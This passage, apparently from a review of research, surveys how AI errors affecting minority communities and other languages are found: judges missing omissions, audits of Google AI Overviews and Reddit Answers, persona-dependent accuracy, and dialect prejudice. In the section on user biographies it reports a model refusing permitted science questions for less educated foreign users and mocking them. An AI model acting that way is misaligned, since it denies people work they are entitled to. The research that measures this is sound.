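Datta and colleagues translated the same questions into every language, so only the language changed. A model that names a capital correctly in English may show signs of uncertainty when asked in Urdu. But if it has learned a common but mistaken account of a small community's history, it may repeat that account without any such signs. A detector that worked equally well in both languages would still miss more errors in Urdu, because the models were wrong about three times as often in Urdu as in English on the questions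 about capitals.

### Why judges overlook omissions

LLM judges also have trouble noticing that something is missing, even when they have all the information they need. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs of medical consultation notes created for the study. One note in each pair was faithful to the consultation, and the other had a single flaw. The judges read a transcript of the consultation and scored the notes.

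Eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or having the judge vote several times didn't solve the problem.

Fox and colleagues suggest that asking whether anything is missing gives a model nothing to look at. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the better of their two methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. They also cite another study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people who know what a note should contain may not share the model's difficulty with omissions.

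The judges' low recall for missing cultural context in *JuICE* may therefore come partly from a general difficulty with omissions, and not just from a lack of cultural knowledge. An answer like ChatGPT's on Captain Cook presents both difficulties. There is no transcript to check it against, so someone has to list the facts that a fair answer should include, and a person who had never heard of the attempted kidnapping wouldn't list it.

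### Checks led by people who know the subject

The Hawaiian educators in Zhao and colleagues' workshops caught several problems that a general fact-checker might miss. One of the researchers' examples was a maths puzzle, written by an AI system for ten-year-olds in Honolulu, in which three friends pick pineapples. Some teachers thought this was a shallow way to make the puzzle Hawaiian, and potentially offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonization of Hawaiʻi. They suggested kalo (taro) instead. Teachers also noticed missing ʻokina, a mark used in written Hawaiian, and phrases that no fluent speaker would put in a letter.

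The puzzle has another fault, which a reader can notice without knowing anything about Hawaiʻi. Leilani picks twice as many pineapples as Kai, Malia picks four more than Leilani, and together they pick 28, so Kai must have picked 4.8 pineapples. Zhao and colleagues discuss the pineapples but don't mention the arithmetic. People with knowledge of a community can add to ordinary checking, but they don't replace it.

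Half of the 22 educators said they had personally come across bias when using AI for teaching. Nobody counted the answers without problems, so this figure isn't an error rate. The researchers also gave a short talk on AI bias first and chose examples they already considered flawed. The workshops therefore show what kinds of error concern these teachers, but not how many they would catch unprompted.

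A community can apply such knowledge on a larger scale by writing scoring criteria for a model to use. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues did this in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* with 10 blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Each group discussed images of two objects and explained what a good picture of each must show.

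The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write its own criteria. For a braille notetaker, an electronic device for blind people, it required a display for visual feedback. For the mridangam, a South Indian drum, it left out the black circle on the drumhead that the instrument needs for its tone. Its criteria for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, were much closer to the community's.

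GPT-4o then used the community's criteria to judge 50 AI-generated images of each object. A member of the research team judged the same images. An image passed only if it met every criterion.

| | Person approved | GPT-4o approved | Agreement | Agreement if GPT-4o had rejected every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
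| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's agreement was around 80%, but so few images were acceptable that a judge that rejected everything would have done at least as well on five of the six objects. GPT-4o approved too many images of every object except the board game.

GPT-4o couldn't always apply the knowledge it had lacked and that the criteria supplied. It agreed with the person 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether an image showed a valid arrangement of braille dots. So expert criteria may not be enough if the judge can't recognize what they describe.

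Community members also disagreed with one another about 33% of the workshop images. Johnson and colleagues left the most disputed points, such as whether a guide cane should have red tape on it, out of the criteria. This made the criteria easier to apply, but a judge using them can't report that the community is divided.

*Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gave a model the community's explanations instead. Over about a month, 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu minority and of the Chakma, the country's largest Indigenous ethnic minority, collected 132 examples of speech they found insensitive and gave reasons for most of them. GPT-4 then assessed posts from this collection, first without the explanations and then with them. One Hindu expert and one expert on Indigenous issues reviewed its responses to ten randomly chosen posts.

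In one post, a member of the Bengali majority told people who wanted the army out of the hills, where many Indigenous people live, that they didn't know how little they knew. Without the explanations, GPT-4 found nothing hurtful or insensitive in the post. With them, it called the post dismissive, which the expert on Indigenous issues considered more accurate. In another post, GPT-4 objected to an offensive word for ethnic minorities, but with or without the explanations, it didn't mention a vulgar insult aimed at Indigenous women, written as internet slang. That post came from a screenshot, and the researchers had kept only its text, so the missing image may have made the insult harder to recognize.

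This is partly a difference in knowledge, such as what the slang means, and partly a difference in values. A supporter of the army might understand the post about it perfectly and still disagree with the expert about whether it is insensitive.

The test may also overstate how useful the explanations would be in practice. GPT-4 could search the collection that the test posts came from, so it may have found an explanation of the same post it was judging. Das and colleagues would need new posts to show that GPT-4 had become better at recognizing insensitive speech in general, and harmless posts to check that it hadn't just become more likely to label any post insensitive.

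Two experts and ten posts are enough to show that a fault exists, and the experts' comments explain why it matters, but a sample this small can't show how common the fault is. If an expert finds a particular fault in one of ten randomly chosen responses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. If the expert finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%.

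## Audits of AI search summaries

The raters in the detection experiments were looking for mistakes, but people using a search engine usually aren't. For many queries, Google shows an AI search summary, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) notes that these summaries reach more than 2 billion people, many of whom may not realize that an AI wrote them. Researchers and journalists have audited the summaries by sending Google lists of queries and checking what came back.

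### From query to summary

For each query, Google's systems first determine whether to show a summary. If so, they retrieve web pages, and a version of Google's Gemini model writes a short answer from those pages and links to them. In principle, retrieval should help most where training text is scarce, but Coelho and colleagues' experiment showed that the benefit depends heavily on finding the right page.

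Errors can enter at every step, and some are harder to notice than others.

| Step | What can go wrong | How a user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to show a summary | The question has no good short answer | By knowing the subject, or reading widely |
| Choosing pages | The best source is missing, or a poor one is included | By knowing what else exists |
| Writing the answer | The text adds a claim or drops a qualification | By reading the linked pages |
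| Adding links | The link doesn't support the sentence beside it | By opening the link |

Anyone with enough patience can catch the faults in the last two rows. However, users open fewer pages when they see a summary. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

Google also seems to filter out some summaries after generating them. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found 157 summaries that were in the code of results pages but hidden from users. About 16% of the hidden summaries had low relevance to the query, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and the hidden ones often contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion content. Vaccination and abortion are well-known controversies, and the filter may not work as well on obscure subjects.

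### How often summaries are wrong

The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The summaries were right 85% of the time. Accuracy rose to 91% when Oumi repeated the test after the Gemini 3 update, according to Supercar Blondie's *Google responds to study suggesting millions of its AI Overviews*. In one error, a summary said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. Oumi also found that many of the right answers had links that didn't support them.

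A Google spokesperson said that the study had "serious holes" and didn't reflect what people actually search for. SimpleQA's questions are mostly obscure, so this is a good reason not to treat 9% as the error rate for all searches. The objection is weaker for questions about small communities, which are often obscure too. But SimpleQA contains few of those questions, so the 9% is little evidence of their error rate, which could be higher or lower.

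Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States, and 7,583 of them produced an AI summary. An LLM judge split the summaries into separate claims and compared each one with the text of the linked pages.

| What the linked pages contained | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| Direct support for the claim | 84.6% |
| Support in broader terms | 4.4% |
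| Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |
| A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Conflicting statements | 1.4% |

About 11% of claims therefore lacked proper support. The average summary made 13 claims, so 58% of summaries had at least one unsupported claim. The 58% figure makes the result easier to reconcile with Oumi's finding about links, which at first looks much worse.

The 11% may be too high. The researchers didn't read linked social media posts or videos, and if those had supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5%. They also checked weather forecasts against pages that had since changed. The LLM judge, however, agreed with human annotators on 98 of 100 sampled claims.

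A bigger limitation is that the study tested whether summaries matched their sources, not whether the summaries were true. A summary would still get a perfect score if it left out facts missing from all its sources.

Health summaries were among the most faithful, with support for 94.8% of their claims, but the sample included only 74 such summaries. More than half of all the queries were about sports. A question has to interest a lot of people before it trends, so the sample probably includes very little about small communities. Xu and colleagues also don't break down the results by the group a query concerns.

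In the study, Google produced a summary for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of other searches. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who type full questions tend to know less about the subject and rely more on the answer. If so, summaries appear more often for people who are less able to spot mistakes in them.

Users can't tell from a summary's wording whether it is wrong. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, a US organization that reviews technology for families. In those tests, Google's AI search features gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence and treated forum posts as comparable to medical institutions and peer-reviewed research. Hosking and colleagues found that raters report fewer errors when the wording is confident, so users are also likely to miss more errors when wrong answers sound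 as confident as right ones.

### Advice on babies and pregnancy

In April 2025, Hu and colleagues sent Google 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy, based on real searches, and 84% produced a visible AI Overview. For 322 questions, the page showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, which is a passage that Google copies from a single website. The researchers compared the two answers by hand.

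They found that 32.3% of the pairs were inconsistent. In 18.7% of pairs the numbers didn't match, and in 11.8% the answers differed in some other way, such as the age or medical history the advice applied to. Only 1.8%, about six pairs, directly contradicted each other on a yes-or-no question. One conflict was over whether feta cheese is safe to eat during pregnancy. Feta can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause a miscarriage.

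These figures aren't error rates, because nobody checked which answer was right. When the answers differed, the snippet may have been the wrong one, or both may have been defensible, as with two estimates of how long baby acne lasts. Matching answers could also share a mistake.

Advice to consult a health professional appeared in 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of snippets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice. A parent who asks when babies start to crawl, for example, doesn't need to be sent to a doctor. For a separate set of questions, mostly about whether something was safe, 13% to 21% of AI Overviews included explicit advice to consult a professional.

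The researchers also tested whether summaries take on the slant of a question. They wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of the same question, such as whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants. In the 118 sets where all three versions produced a summary, the slant of the question had no statistically significant relationship with the slant of the summary. The result was fairly close to the usual threshold (p = 0.08), so a weak effect remains possible.

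The audit had no comparison topic, so it can't show whether Google's summaries are less consistent about pregnancy than about back pain or car insurance. It also didn't separately examine groups of mothers whose needs differ, such as disabled women.

### Sources on detransition

In *Anti-Transgender Disinformation in the Age of Algorithmic Search Summaries*, Beers (2025) examined a subject on which sources conflict. One search was "how many trans people detransition". To detransition is to return to publicly identifying with the sex recorded at birth. Google's summary began with the statement that the rate was thought to be low, but that there was no definitive consensus because of limitations in the research.

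The only source for that sentence was a blog post by the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM), a group that disputes the evidence for medical transition in young people. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil-rights organization, calls SEGM a hub of anti-LGBTQ+ pseudoscience. The summary also cited three peer-reviewed articles, and SEGM had paid the fees that made two of them free to read. Beers then ran 20 more searches on detransition rates. Google produced summaries for 18 of them, and all 18 cited at least one source that SEGM was sponsoring or had sponsored.

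Beers proposes two ways such summaries can mislead. The first is source selection. Summaries can draw on articles that anyone can read, so a group that pays to make favourable articles free also makes them easier for Google's system to use. If Beers is right, the problem is that one side has made more of its material available. This differs from data scarcity, because plenty has been written about detransition.

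The second is neutral paraphrase. For the search "is my child trans or confused", a summary advised worried parents to contact a therapist who specializes in gender identity. Its source was a post by a Christian organization, Unleash the Gospel, which recommended a therapist with a Christian perspective who would try to reverse the child's transgender identification. The summary left out the religious language and the therapy's aim, both of which would have been clear to a reader of the original post.

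Xu and colleagues' method could easily miss this. The post recommends a therapist, so a judge might count the claim as supported in broader terms even though the summary conceals what kind of therapy the author wanted. Detecting the problem requires reading the source carefully or knowing something about the organization behind it.

The accuracy of the summary about detransition rates is harder to settle. Beers thinks it manufactures doubt about a consensus that detransition is rare. The World Professional Association for Transgender Health, an international body of clinicians and researchers, similarly wrote in its 2022 standards of care that decisions to detransition appear to be rare. But the Cass Review, which England's health service commissioned as an independent review of gender services for young people, concluded in 2024 that the share of people treated with hormones who later detransition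 is unknown because there are too few long-term studies.

Google's sentence combined the two positions. A rater who used the clinicians' standards as the reference answer might object to the second half, while a rater who used the Cass Review would probably accept all of it, and both could know the literature well. Some of the disagreement is also about definitions, since counting everyone who stops taking hormones gives a different rate from counting only people who change how they identify.

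The 18 results are also less decisive than they look. All the searches concerned nearly the same question, so the same few articles may have kept turning up. SEGM's paying to make an article free to read doesn't show that the article is unreliable, or that a summary citing it is false. Similar searches on another medical dispute would have shown whether advocacy groups are unusually prominent in answers about transgender people, but Beers didn't run any.

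Beers also suggests that the word "confused" in the parent's search may have led Google to sceptical sources. Hu and colleagues' test gives some reason to doubt this, but it was about juice and cheese rather than a subject with two opposing bodies of writing. On detransition, even changing "detransition rate" to "detransition rates" produced different percentages and sources.

### Corrections after publicity

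In January 2026, the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of what specialists recommend. Another summary listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Google said most of its summaries were accurate and helpful. It removed the summaries for the liver searches that the Guardian had publicized, but the newspaper found that slightly reworded searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced summaries.

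A more widely publicized failure came that August. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, followed up a Reddit user's discovery by searching for "I'm alone with an African". The summary they got included advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. A search about an Indian produced similar advice. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, reports that when the person was British, Google suggested making a cup of tea. The search researcher Bhaskar Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, reports getting a harmful answer for that search but not for the same search about a Christian or a Hindu.

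Google agreed that the results were "not what they should be" and said it was working on improvements. It also said that the answers varied with the exact search and weren't specific to any one group. This is partly true, since a search about a Haitian produced a reply that nationality made no difference. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) adds that Google pointed to the word "alone". That word could explain why a safety warning appeared, but not why a search about an Indian produced one when a search about a Briton didn't.

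The fault doesn't seem to come only from the pages Google retrieved. Saliou (2026) tried similar prompts on three chatbots in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, an article for the French technology site Next. According to Hajdari, all three were more favourable towards Western nationalities than towards several African ones and presented Roma people as dangerous. The most likely cause is a stereotype common in training text, which retrieving better web pages wouldn't remove.

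The timing shows how the correction went.

- **20 August:** Google said it was working on improvements.
- **23 August:** The French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a summary that offered police numbers to someone alone with an Algerian.
- **26 August:** HuffPost reported that the same prompts now produced neutral answers or requests for more context.
- **28 August:** The Italian fact-checking site Facta reported that some answers were still biased, in Capoccia (2026), *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*.

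So the fix covered the well-known wordings within about a week but apparently missed some others. In both this case and the Guardian's liver searches, corrections didn't fully extend beyond the examples that journalists had publicized.

This evidence comes from spot checks, which can overstate or understate how often errors occur. Mitra points out that answers probably vary with the place, time and user, and perhaps at random. If a bad answer appears one time in five, three retests in a row will all miss it about half the time, even if Google has fixed nothing. To be reasonably confident that a bad answer now appears less than 5% of the time, a tester would need to run the same search about 59 times without seeing it. A proper test would also choose a list of rewordings in advance and run them before and after the correction.

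Users could catch the racist answers without specialist knowledge. They changed only the group in the sentence and compared the results, and the screenshots were shocking enough to spread. No similar comparison would reveal a mix-up between two Māui stories, and the error wouldn't spread in the same way. If Google's corrections depend heavily on publicity, Google will tend to fix errors that outsiders can recognize and leave the rest.

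### Questions from small communities on Reddit

Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature, summarizes users' posts and comments. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions based on real posts in ten large discussion communities on Reddit and ten smaller ones. They asked each question three times, which makes this the only one of these audits to measure how much answers change between runs.

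| | Large communities | Small communities |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of subscribers | 3.5 million | 210,000 |
| Pairs of runs with exactly the same sources | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Source posts from the question's own community | 17.7% | 15.7% |
| Answers that cited the original post | 35.7% | 42.6% |

Sources were less stable for questions from small communities than for those from large ones. When the sources stayed the same, the text usually did too, so most of the variation came from retrieval. But the overall meaning of the answers was almost as stable for small communities as for large ones, and the system was better at finding the original post when it came from a small community.

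About two-thirds of the posts used to answer small communities' questions came from larger communities. This is partly because a small community has more communities above it in size, and those larger communities contain more posts. The figure may therefore overstate how much large groups speak for small ones. For large communities' questions, 61.8% of the posts came from smaller communities.

How the system selects comments within a discussion is more worrying. Reddit users vote comments up or down, and the typical selected comment scored higher than 91% of the comments in its discussion. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of the total but only 0.53% of those selected. If most of a community's members vote down a correct point because it is unfamiliar to them, the summary will probably leave it out. The voters then act much like uninformed raters, except that their judgements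 affect what the system reads instead of how the company trains it.

Reddit Answers also favoured formal comments over personal ones. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but 0.06% of the summaries. Some of that fall was inevitable because summaries describe other people's experiences, but they could still attribute an experience to one user. Without that attribution, readers can't tell one person's story from general advice. This omission resembles the paraphrase that Beers describes, and it particularly affects knowledge from lived experience.

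None of this shows that answers to small communities' questions were less accurate, because the researchers didn't grade accuracy. The smaller communities also weren't necessarily marginalized, since they included ones about marriage, jobs in the United Kingdom and personal finance in New Zealand. The researchers removed details such as age, gender and nationality from most questions, which made the test cleaner but also removed much of the information that would connect a question to a particular group.

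### A matched comparison

None of these audits had experts grade answers on matched topics about a majority and a minority. The test that changed the nationality in "I'm alone with" came closest to a matched design, but it looked for prejudice rather than factual accuracy.

An audit that filled this gap would be large but manageable. If 10% of summaries were wrong on majority topics and 15% on minority topics, researchers would need to grade roughly 700 summaries for each type of topic for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If Google showed summaries for about 65% of questions, as in Xu and colleagues' data, they would need to ask nearly 1,100 questions for each type. Running the same question several times would help measure how stable the answers are, but it wouldn't replace new questions.

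For each wrong summary, the graders could also record whether a reliable page on the subject existed and whether Google had linked to it. If no such page existed, the scarcity of text would be enough to explain the error. If one existed but Google didn't link to it, the error would have come from source selection. If Google linked to it and the summary was still wrong, the error would have come from the writing step, where any effect of raters' ignorance on the model's training would be most likely to appear.

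## Whether answers change with who asks and what is checked

The audits of search summaries mostly changed the question. Other experiments keep the question the same and change the user's language or what the model is told about the user. Testers mostly see the answers that people like themselves get, so if a system makes more mistakes for other users, testers could miss those mistakes even on subjects they know well.

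### A biography in front of the question

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and science. They asked each question with a short first-person biography in front of it and, for comparison, without one. They had GPT-4 write many of the biographies, asking for someone "very educated" or "very uneducated" and sometimes adding that the person "speaks poor English".

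In the most controlled comparison, the two biographies from each country differed only in education. The table shows the share of science questions each model got right.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
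| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude did far worse for the less educated Iranian, while GPT-4 showed no significant difference for anyone. Llama did worse with every biography, and its second-lowest score was for the more educated American. On the questions about misconceptions, Llama's best score was for the less educated Iranian. With a different set of biographies, GPT-4's science score fell slightly for less educated users, to between 93% and 94%, but it also fell for Americans.

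Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. The study counted these separately from wrong answers, but they still lower the share of correct answers. Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a user biography. It refused some questions about nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks for less educated users from Iran or Russia. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 43.7% of the time, and sometimes imitated broken English.

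The imitation suggests that Claude may have treated some biographies as characters to play. The models had no instructions on what to do with the biography, and a model playing an uneducated character might well pick wrong answers. People don't usually introduce themselves this way before a science question, although chatbots with a memory feature carry personal details between conversations.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters may be partly responsible. Raters with little expertise may prefer answers that match what they already believe, so training could teach a model to give less accurate answers to less educated users. The experiment didn't test this. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot did learn to treat users differently. But GPT-4 showed little of the effect, even though OpenAI also trained it on human feedback.

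All three models date from the first half of 2024. MIT News' *AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* describes the findings in the present tense and reports significant drops for all three models on both sets of questions, a stronger claim than the table above supports. The study is good evidence that a few details about a user could badly disrupt one leading model in 2024, but it doesn't show how often this happens with current models.

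### One sentence about a patient

The more recent *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) made a much smaller change, adding a sentence that stated the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both to 2,364 questions from US medical licensing exams. The sentence was not meant to affect the answer. It describes the patient rather than the person asking, but people who ask a chatbot about their own health are both.

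GPT-5.1, the most accurate of the nine models tested, got 89.2% of the original questions right. Its score fell by 0.8 points when the patient was described as "heterosexual" and by 1.4 points when the patient was described as "homosexual". Most of the other models followed the same pattern, so adding any irrelevant sentence probably causes part of the loss. The difference between the two orientations was statistically significant for only two of the nine models. The largest difference was for OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, which lost 2.7 points for one orientation and 7.2 for the other.

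The gap was clearer when the models answered without multiple-choice options. GPT-5.1 then lost 3.8 points for a homosexual patient and 0.6 for a heterosexual one. Another OpenAI model graded these answers, and its grades matched an intensive-care doctor's 89% of the time.

Testoni and Calixto also measured whether a model's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. They asked each multiple-choice question ten times and calculated:

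confidence = 1 − H ÷ log 4

H, the entropy of the ten answers, measures how widely they are spread over the four options. Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, and an even spread gives 0. The Brier score is the average squared difference between this confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. For six of the nine models, including GPT-5.1, the score was significantly worse with "homosexual" than with "heterosexual". If a hospital sent only low-confidence answers to a doctor, this filter would therefore be less reliable for gay patients.

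In one case, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease. When the case described the patient as homosexual, the model attributed the failure to HIV instead and remained highly confident, although nothing else in the case pointed to HIV. A lack of training text can't easily explain this error, since much medical writing links gay men with HIV. A rater with no medical training would probably find the answer plausible, but a kidney specialist would probably reject it.

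Sexual orientation can change the odds of some diagnoses, as Testoni and Calixto acknowledge, so a model that takes it into account isn't always making a mistake. They also report that combining orientation with religion often made models perform worse, but not consistently for GPT-5.1, which lost less accuracy when the patient was homosexual and Catholic than when the patient was just homosexual.

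### Sympathetic answers with unsupported assumptions

Personal details can also change an answer without making the advice much worse. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026), Callihoo, Singh and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.3 in March 2026 on 50 questions that people had sent to therapists. They asked each question as written, with a statement that the person was straight, and with a statement that the person was gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer or transgender.

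ChatGPT mentioned the person's identity in response to 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions and 2 of the 50 straight ones. It focused on identity unnecessarily in 9 of the LGBTQIA+ cases and none of the straight ones. For example, a man depressed because of chronic pain mentioned being gay only in passing, but got advice about what "many gay men rely heavily on". The practical advice was otherwise much the same.

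The comparison is slightly uneven because people rarely say they are straight before asking about depression, while someone who mentions being gay may expect the answer to take it into account. The researchers also counted a fault if it appeared in any of three attempts, which raises all the figures. But some answers made claims about the person's life that nothing in the question supported. These claims sounded kind, so a rater checking for hostility would probably have approved them.

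Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency AI*, tested whether models give different people different facts. They asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating each request for 100 invented American users. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, and the average was 0.87 out of 1. Answers varied most on the job market and least on the leaders of the G7 countries.

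These scores are weak evidence about errors, because two people can get different facts that are all true. Each request also described the user's work, so a nurse and a lorry driver might reasonably get different facts about jobs. Banyas and colleagues don't report how similar the answers would be if the same user asked twice, so readers can't tell how much of the variation was due to the user.

### Voting questions in English and Spanish

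In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, asked six models the same questions in English and Spanish about voting in ten US states (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). Analysts compared the answers with official information. ISD also asked leading questions based on false or misleading election claims to see whether the models would refute them.

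| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Voting answers that were accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Voting answers that were outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |
| Misleading claims refuted | 91% | 89% |

Most of the 16-point gap came from omissions. The Spanish answers more often gave the basic rule correctly but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot for someone without identification. Every model did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, and Meta's Muse Spark from 61% to 38%.

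The models could often produce the missing information in English, so a lack of facts can't be the whole explanation. Differences in searching may be part of the explanation. When asked about misleading claims, the models gave no links in about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish ones. On the ordinary voting questions, only a third of all answers without sources were complete, and less than a tenth of those in Spanish. Raters may also have checked Spanish answers less thoroughly during training, but the study has no evidence of this.

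The gap is small on misleading claims, and false claims about elections are a fault that companies and journalists look for. The models had plenty of published fact-checks to draw on, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to new or very local rumours. Even among the claims they tested, five of the six models failed to refute one about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. An LLM judge graded these answers, and analysts checked only 5% of its decisions.

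*AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit by the news-rating company NewsGuard, also found that ten leading chatbots produced more false claims in Spanish than in English, and failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese. The newer models may have improved, or the American election claims may have been easier to recognize.

ISD asked each question only once and chose states with changing or disputed rules, so its figures don't show how accurate the models are across the country. ChatGPT may also have changed since. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced on October 20 that ChatGPT now included voting information in several languages from the non-profit Democracy Works.

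### When the gap depends on the judge

Some measured differences between groups may come from the judge rather than the answers. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) generated mental-health questions in different styles from invented patients of different races and genders. Three models answered the questions, and three LLM judges recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, seek medical care, or get a test or see a specialist.

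The researchers measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The average kappa was 0.118, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two of the judges agreed 97.6% of the time about tests and specialists, but their kappa was 0 because both nearly always answered "no" and they didn't agree on the exceptions.

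The choice of judge could reverse a result. In one judge's ratings, questions written without much detail received significantly more advice to seek medical care than detailed ones, while in another's ratings of the same answers they received significantly less. This reversal concerns only writing style, since the treatment advice did not differ significantly by race or gender.

The judges were small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and stronger ones may agree more often. But the two much stronger judges in *WHBench*, the women's health benchmark, gave the same rating only about half the time. Results from a single LLM judge should therefore be checked against people or a second judge, as Testoni and Calixto did with a doctor. Disagreement between judges doesn't affect the multiple-choice results, because the correct option is fixed in advance.

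### Prejudice about dialect

Whether training removes a fault may depend on whether raters recognize it. The best-known evidence comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared what models wrote about African Americans with what they wrote about people who used African American English but whose race was not stated. In a typical pair of texts, one began "I be so happy when I wake up" and the other "I am so happy when I wake up", and the model had to predict what kind of person would say each.

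To study the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They scored the words each model associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When the question named the group | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| When only the dialect differed | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the first improvement was statistically significant. Across all the models that Hofmann and colleagues tested, dialect also affected verdicts in imaginary court cases where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English.

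The researchers' explanation is that people know about open racism and remove it, while fewer recognize prejudice about dialect. Common sets of training feedback contained no examples teaching a model to treat the two dialects equally, and the usual tests didn't measure dialect prejudice. This fits the idea that training corrects only the faults raters can see. However, the two models compared may differ in other ways, and nobody tried using raters who knew more about dialect prejudice.

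Later work has found the same prejudice in newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, the differences between the dialects were mostly small to moderate. The differences grew when the models rated both versions of a tweet together, as they might when ranking job applicants. The three models came out in 2024, so this is not evidence about the best current ones.

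In the side-by-side test, naming the dialect increased the bias of two of the three models. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hofmann and colleagues' finding that bias falls when race is mentioned explicitly, because the test named the dialect and not the race of its speakers. Training may have taught models not to disparage Black people without teaching them not to disparage "African American Vernacular English", which would make the correction even narrower.

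Some of the measured bias may be a reaction to informal writing. The largest differences were in how articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated the tweets seemed, and the standard versions were crowdworkers' rewrites. But Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects and text with errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't adequately explain their results. Both studies use the same 2,019 pairs of tweets, and *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), which extends the method to Nigerian varieties of English, takes its sentences from the same collection.

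The effects of scarce data and biased judges are hard to separate here too. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American Language makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove it. The paper also cites research in which reward models were less accurate on text in this dialect and often scored it lower. Training with those reward models would steer a system away from the dialect, even if no rater meant to penalize it.

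### When avoiding offence causes errors

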